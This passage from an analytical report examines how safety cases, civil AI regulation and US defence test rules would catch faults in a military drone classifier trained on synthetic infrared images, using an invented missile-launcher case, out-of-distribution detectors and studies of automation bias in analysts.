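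| The simulated ground cools like real ground | Infrared footage of terrain without vehicles | All the footage comes from one dry week |
| The simulated camera matches the real one | Laboratory measurements of noise and blur | New software in the camera changes its images |
| The images cover the whole period and its weather | Image counts by time, cloud, wind, engine state and viewing angle | No images show a half-warm engine |
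| The remaining differences do not matter to the detector | Its errors on matched real and simulated images of the T-72 at dusk | The trial covered too few evenings to show a difference |

The last row matters most, because the detector might be sensitive to something the first four rows don't measure. It is also the hardest to fill, because each evening counts as roughly one independent trial, however many frames it yields. The developer must keep these measurements separate from any used to tune the simulator.

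If the target is a launcher that nobody on the developer's side has ever measured, the first and last rows have to use a similar vehicle. The case then needs an extra claim, that the launcher cools like that vehicle, and the developer may have only engineering judgement to support it. Writing the claim down adds no evidence, but it gives a reviewer a specific sentence to reject, or a reason to exclude dusk from the approved conditions.

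Even a sound branch would support only one premise in the larger case. Other premises would have to cover the detector's measured performance on real images, its behaviour outside the approved conditions and the people who check its alarms.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had completed a safety case for the aircraft not long before, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that it had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire, and that most of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. An independent reviewer who looks for counter-evidence is as important as the safety case itself, and a table like the one above is useful mainly if someone trying to refute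 the safety case fills in the third column.

### What does not carry over to weapons

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EASA's founding regulation similarly excludes aircraft while they carry out military activities. A company that sells one vehicle detector to both an army and a civilian border agency would still have to comply with the Act for the civilian use. The army could ask to see the same evidence, but the Act does not require it to do so.

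A defence ministry could adopt the civil methods voluntarily. British safety cases for aircraft show that the form of these methods can transfer, but the assumptions behind them transfer less well.

Civil regimes assume that nobody is deliberately creating conditions outside the operating domain. An enemy will favour the disguises that a detector handles badly, whereas fog forms regardless of how well a landing aid handles it. The same problem affects ISO 21448's search for unknown hazards. On the road, each discovery leaves fewer hazards to find, although new vehicles and road layouts add some. In a war, the enemy deliberately keeps adding more.

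EASA asks for tests on inputs designed to fool a model and for protection against tampering with training data, but its completeness check assumes that experts can list the parameters and their ranges. They can do this for weather and viewing angle, for a tank as well as for a runway, but the enemy determines the range of camouflage and decoys.

The fallback also differs. A car that leaves its domain can stop, and a landing aid can hand over to the pilots. A weapon that does not fire when its sensor shows something unfamiliar also protects civilians, but it may leave soldiers exposed to a launcher it did not attack. An enemy could exploit this rule by making everything look unfamiliar. Commanders may still want it, because a second sensor can often confirm the target.

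Large civilian fleets supply real data that armed forces lack. A thousand robotaxis each driving 300 kilometres a day would cover about 110 million kilometres a year (invented but plausible numbers). Their recordings also often show the right answer within seconds, because a shape that was uncertain at 80 metres is plainly a pedestrian at 20. The developer can use these recordings to replace weak synthetic images and to check claims made before release.

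This contrast is weaker for equipment that drones have filmed in Ukraine than for hidden launchers or weapons kept in storage until a war begins. Correct labels are also harder to obtain, because an analyst may never learn whether a destroyed vehicle was a launcher or a lorry, and no recording identifies the launchers that the detector missed.

The third assumption is that failures become public. Aviation authorities investigate serious accidents and publish reports that other manufacturers use. ITS America's *AV Policy Framework* (2025) notes that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports on vehicles with automated driving systems since 2021. NHTSA also publishes the data. Armed forces have good reason to hide which vehicles their models miss, because an enemy would use that information. A classified exchange among allied testers could preserve part of the benefit.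 However, the people best placed to report a false alarm are often killed in the resulting strike, and a classified exchange would not help outsiders check a claim that the strike hit a military target.

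## Which synthetic-data failures the regimes would catch

Suppose an army wants software that finds a rare missile launcher in infrared video from drones and marks it for an analyst, who decides whether to select it as a target. The developer has 12 real images of the launcher, renders 4,000 more and adds 6,000 real images of trucks. The case and its numbers are invented, and the project has five faults:

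- The renderer leaves out the faint fixed pattern that a real infrared camera adds to every frame. Only launcher images are rendered, so a clean frame predicts "launcher".
- Crews often park the launcher under a heat-blocking net, and no training image shows a net.
- Mobile cranes with folded booms look much like the launcher, and the truck images include no cranes.
- The developer chose the alarm threshold using rendered launchers.
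- The developer tested the classifier on 1,000 new launcher images from the same renderer and 1,000 more real trucks.

The test score is almost perfect because clean frames distinguish rendered launchers from real trucks, whatever the vehicles look like. The training error would not reveal the problem either, because a classifier that used only the clean-frame cue would mislabel just the 12 real launchers as trucks, an error rate of 0.12% across 10,012 images.

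### Five faults and six stages

The table rates how likely competent staff are to find each fault if they follow the rule or guidance for their stage and do nothing more. "Possible" means the result depends on a choice left to the staff. The first three stages follow US rules and guidance. The civil-style audit follows EASA's draft objectives for aviation, which do not bind armed forces.

| Fault | Data checks | Developmental tests | Operational tests | Senior or legal review | Civil-style audit | Monitoring in use |
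|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact in launcher images only | Possible | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Late, if at all |
| No launchers under nets | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Late, if at all |
| No cranes | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Threshold set on renderings | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Likely | Late, if at all |
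| Test images from the same renderer | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |

An auditor could count the real and rendered images in each class and spot the danger of the artifact without opening an image. Here 99.7% of the launcher images are rendered and none of the truck images are. The Department of Defense's manual for operational testers requires a record of where the data came from, but not a count by class. A separate instruction requires staff to accredit data for each intended use, but in early 2025 the department still had no official guidance on how to do that.

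The count shows only that the classifier could have learned the wrong cue. To find out whether it did, testers need real launchers that were not in the training set. If the developer held back all 12 real images, a classifier that finds half of real launchers would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of getting them all right. Twelve correct answers would still be consistent with a miss rate as high as 22%, or higher if the images show only two or three vehicles.

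A developer who cannot spare the images could train three classifiers, each on eight real launchers, and test each on the other four, keeping all pictures of a vehicle in the same group. This tests the training recipe, but the classifier the army fields could still behave differently. The guidebook for developmental testers also suggests comparing a model's results on real and synthetic inputs during training and applying explanation tools to each kind separately. On rendered launchers, such a tool might show that empty ground influences the classifier's output as much as the vehicle does.

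Operational testers with a real launcher would probably find the artifact in an afternoon. Without one, they would have to use a stand-in, such as a truck carrying a dummy missile tube. If the classifier labeled the stand-in a truck, they could not tell whether the classifier had failed or the stand-in was unrealistic.

Even after the developer removes the artifact, the threshold can still be wrong. As in the Thales sonar tests, the classifier could rank real targets fairly well and still miss most of them, because they score below a threshold chosen on renderings. The developer could instead set the threshold using only the real trucks, then count how many held-back launchers score above it. If nine of the 12 did, the true recall could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

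Testing a model on images from the same renderer as its training images is a common-cause failure, and here it hides both the artifact and the bad threshold. Operational testers should at least notice the shared renderer, because their plan must state which test data are synthetic and how they relate to the training data. The manual lets them decide whether the test is good enough.

Testing on more uncovered launchers would not reveal that nets are missing. EASA's completeness check counts images for each combination of listed conditions, so it would find the gap only if someone had listed nets. Once testers know about nets, they can render some as an early warning, but the drop in performance may not match the drop on real images. In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), a hand detector trained on real images lost 47.3 points of mAP on synthetic images of gloved hands but only 12.7 on real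 ones. Adding synthetic images to its training raised the score on real gloves by 18.1 points, so training on rendered nets would probably help the classifier too. The developer would have to add nets to trucks as well, or the classifier would learn to use nets as its next shortcut for identifying launchers.

Cranes are easy to film, but testers have to think of including them. A random sample may not help much. If one heavy vehicle in 500 is a crane, 1,000 test images would include about two, and false alarms on both would add only 0.2 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. But near a building site, the same fault could produce most of the alarms.

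| Fault | Evidence that would expose it | Stage that should demand it | Whether a rule requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact in launcher images only | Counts of real and rendered images by class, and results on real launchers kept out of training | Developmental testing | No. The guidebook recommends comparing results on real and synthetic inputs |
| Threshold set on renderings | A record of the images used to set it, and recall at that threshold on real launchers | Developmental testing, then operational testing | Partly. The manual requires recall as a metric, but the test images may be synthetic |
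| Test images from the same renderer | The software, 3D model and reference photographs behind each test image | Operational testing | Partly. Testers must describe where the data came from but need not reject them |
| No launchers under nets | Recent intelligence on how crews hide the launcher, and real images of vehicles under such nets | Operational testing | Left to testers, who decide what counts as "operationally representative" |
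| No cranes | A list of civilian vehicles in the area that resemble the launcher, and real images of each | Operational testing and legal review | Left to testers and lawyers. No rule requires the list |

Testing on a few real launchers kept out of training would expose three of the faults at once: the artifact, the bad threshold and the misleading test score. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) likewise says that only test data from the real distribution can reliably show whether a synthetic training set helps. US rules require testers to disclose synthetic test images but set no minimum number of real targets. The civil-style audit does better on these three faults because it traces every dataset to its source and gives preference to real test images.

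The nets and cranes are harder to catch because the developer, tester and auditor may all work from the same list of conditions. If nets are not on that list, the developer will not render them, the tester will not look for them and the auditor will find no unfilled entry. Another review would help only if it brought in someone with different knowledge, such as an intelligence officer who follows the launcher's crews or a local driver who knows the cranes.

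Senior review would add little. This classifier does not require it, and if the army put the classifier into a drone that selected its own targets, the senior officials would be reviewing a file from the same testers. The drone would also come under the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which includes advice on testing after acceptance and on runtime assurance, where a simpler monitor takes over if the main system misbehaves. The guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not cover the same classifier on an analyst's screen.

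### Monitoring after fielding

Under the Department of Defense's manual, a test strategy must include a plan for monitoring the system, and the programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. Test organisations must also support automatic alerts or shut-offs. The manual specifies no measurements or limits, so a programme could comply with a plan that would find only one of the five faults, the cranes.

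The cranes are the exception because analysts see false alarms but not misses. An analyst who has rejected the same crane ten times will probably complain, but a launcher missed under a net gives analysts nothing to complain about. If one vehicle in 10,000 is a launcher and analysts check 1,000 randomly chosen unmarked vehicles a week, they will find a missed launcher about once every ten weeks. It is more efficient to keep the video and recheck it when another source, such as a radar that tracks a missile to its launch point, shows where a launcher was.

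That requires logs that record the model version, the threshold, the scores of vehicles that did not trigger an alarm, each analyst's decision, and the time each decision took. If the logs contain only alarms, nobody can tell whether a missed launcher scored 0.79 against a threshold of 0.8, which would suggest that the threshold caused the miss, or 0.02, which would suggest that the artifact or the net did.

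The Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testers describes the usual way to detect drift, which is to compare recent inputs with the data used for training and testing. It warns that this may require instrumentation that no single mission needs, so someone has to ask for it during design. Even then, a drift monitor would have difficulty detecting that a launcher's crew had started using nets, because one launcher in 10,000 vehicles barely changes any average.

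Updates need new tests even when they look minor. Lowering the classifier's threshold changes precision and recall even though the weights stay the same, and new camera software can change the noise that the classifier relies on. Testers can rerun past failures on each new version to see whether old faults have come back. But the developer has probably trained on those images by then, so testers still need new real images to measure the error rate.

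### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An obvious remedy for omissions is a second program that warns when an image is unlike anything in the training set. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. A common method uses the classifier's embeddings. Let z(x) be the embedding of a new image x, scaled to length 1, and z(t) the same for a reference image t. The detector computes

d(x) = the smallest distance between z(x) and any z(t)

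and flags the image if d(x) exceeds a limit, which the developer typically sets so that the detector flags 1% of familiar images.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this method on classifiers trained on synthetic radar images. The team, from US Navy and Air Force laboratories and a contractor, used the simulated half of SAMPLE with heavy random noise added, then examined four of 50 classifiers closely:

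| Images | Share the detector flagged | Classifier's accuracy on the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise like the training images | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, with the radar looking down at 30 degrees | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% | – |

The detector flagged most clean simulated images as unfamiliar although the classifiers handled them well, so it was partly responding to the absence of the added noise. Among the real images from similar angles, the classifiers got 52% to 78% of the flagged ones right and 8% to 24% of the unflagged ones wrong. The flagged images contained 23% to 56% of each classifier's errors. Rainey and colleagues conclude that the method is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. The results may even overstate the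 method's performance, since the team chose the noise level using some of the real test images.

Sending every flagged image to an analyst would also take a lot of time. If a unit's drones filmed 5,000 vehicles a day and the detector flagged the same 16% to 32%, analysts would have 800 to 1,600 extra images to check, which would take about 2.2 to 4.4 hours at ten seconds each. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sets the standard that a monitor should make a system safer without making it less available.

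How the detector fails depends on which images it treats as familiar. If a developer trains the detector only on synthetic images, it may flag almost every real one. Odunlami and colleagues trained a network to tell real photographs from generated pictures of the same animals, and it was right almost every time, so there is a difference that a detector could pick up. The heavy noise in the Navy and Air Force experiment probably kept the share of real images flagged lower.

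In the launcher case, the opposite failure is more likely because the 6,000 real trucks make real images familiar. A launcher under a net is a warm, truck-sized object in a real frame. A classifier that identifies launchers by their clean frames would place the netted launcher among the trucks, and the detector would not flag it because it would have close neighbours there.

Cranes may get past the detector too. *COOkeD* (2025) notes that new classes are harder to detect when their images otherwise look like those of the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the whole approach for new kinds of object. A classifier's features separate the classes it knows, so they may not include whatever distinguishes a crane from a launcher. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*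 (2024) describes a related problem in radar imagery, where a threshold that separates known from unknown targets becomes less accurate as more unknown targets appear.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should flag. Some want classifiers to cope with any change in weather or sensor, and detectors to flag only new kinds of object. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes in appearance make an image unfit for the task, and that there is no universal definition of which changes do. An army would want the classifier to recognise a launcher under a net if possible and the detector to flag it if not, so testers have to measure the two together.

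Results from robotics are more encouraging. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns a humanoid robot's normal behaviour in simulation and detects departures from it on the real machine. Over 78 real trials, it detected 89% of the abnormal cases, with fewer false alarms than comparable methods. However, engineers can accurately simulate their own robot but not an enemy's launcher.

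*SAFECAST* (2026) tested a detector of robot failures that was trained in simulation and then calibrated on real examples. The detector reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real data. Both detectors had ranking scores below 0.5, which is normally the score for guessing, so the result only weakly supports the approach.

An army could still use a detector to catch gross problems such as a broken sensor. To find out whether the detector would also catch an omission from the training data, testers could leave out a known vehicle type, show the finished system real images of that vehicle and count how many the detector flags. The manual for operational testers requires some examples unlike the training data, but not this experiment.

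The classifier's confidence scores are no better a safeguard until someone calibrates them on real images, and 12 images are too few for that. If only 70% of vehicles that score 0.9 are launchers, there is still a 25% chance that at least ten out of 12 such vehicles will be, which would look like good calibration. In use, analysts' decisions gradually supply more labels, but only for vehicles that scored above the threshold, and only if the analysts are right.

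### What an operator can check

An analyst looking at a marked vehicle can often check its outline, size and surroundings, and may be able to tell a crane's boom from a missile tube in a few seconds of infrared video. The analyst cannot see through a net, tell from the picture what a lorry is carrying, or review a vehicle that the classifier never marked. Nothing on the screen shows whether the developer set the classifier's threshold using rendered images.

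People sometimes accept a wrong suggestion even when the picture contains the answer, a tendency known as automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured it in 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could change their answer.

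When the AI was wrong and all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8% of trials, compared with 18% for the public, according to a statistical model that adjusted for other differences between the groups. The paper's lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The cadets' result is encouraging, but the study tested students in a survey. Their mistakes had no consequences, and they received far more wrong advice than users of a good classifier would. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with variable ones. In the harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, and participants, much like an analyst looking at a net, had no way to check the advice.

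Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials after hearing that the adviser had gone through extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% after hearing that testing was still under way. Changing answers more often for a tested adviser is sensible if the testing was good. But in the invented case, if the launcher classifier got its near-perfect score in tests on images from its own renderer, telling analysts the score would make them less likely to catch the classifier's mistakes.

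Rejecting a correct output can also kill people. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board, after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by the ship's combat system. They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, but this probably overstates distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include cases in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Distrust could still be a problem for the launcher classifier, because if nine alarms in ten turned out to be cranes, analysts might start dismissing alarms at a glance, including correct ones.

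The wider evidence on automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and many of the positive studies used online workers with little reason to check the advice. Findings on the effect of time pressure also conflict, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists. In some studies people relied on automation more when they were short of time, and in others they relied on it less.

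An army therefore has to test its own analysts. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, but does not specify a method. For the launcher classifier, testers could mix real video of cranes marked as launchers with correctly marked vehicles, give analysts the time they would have in combat, and record how many cranes the analysts accept as launchers. They should also include unmarked launchers, or stand-ins if they have none, to measure how often analysts notice a vehicle without a box around it, which Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure.
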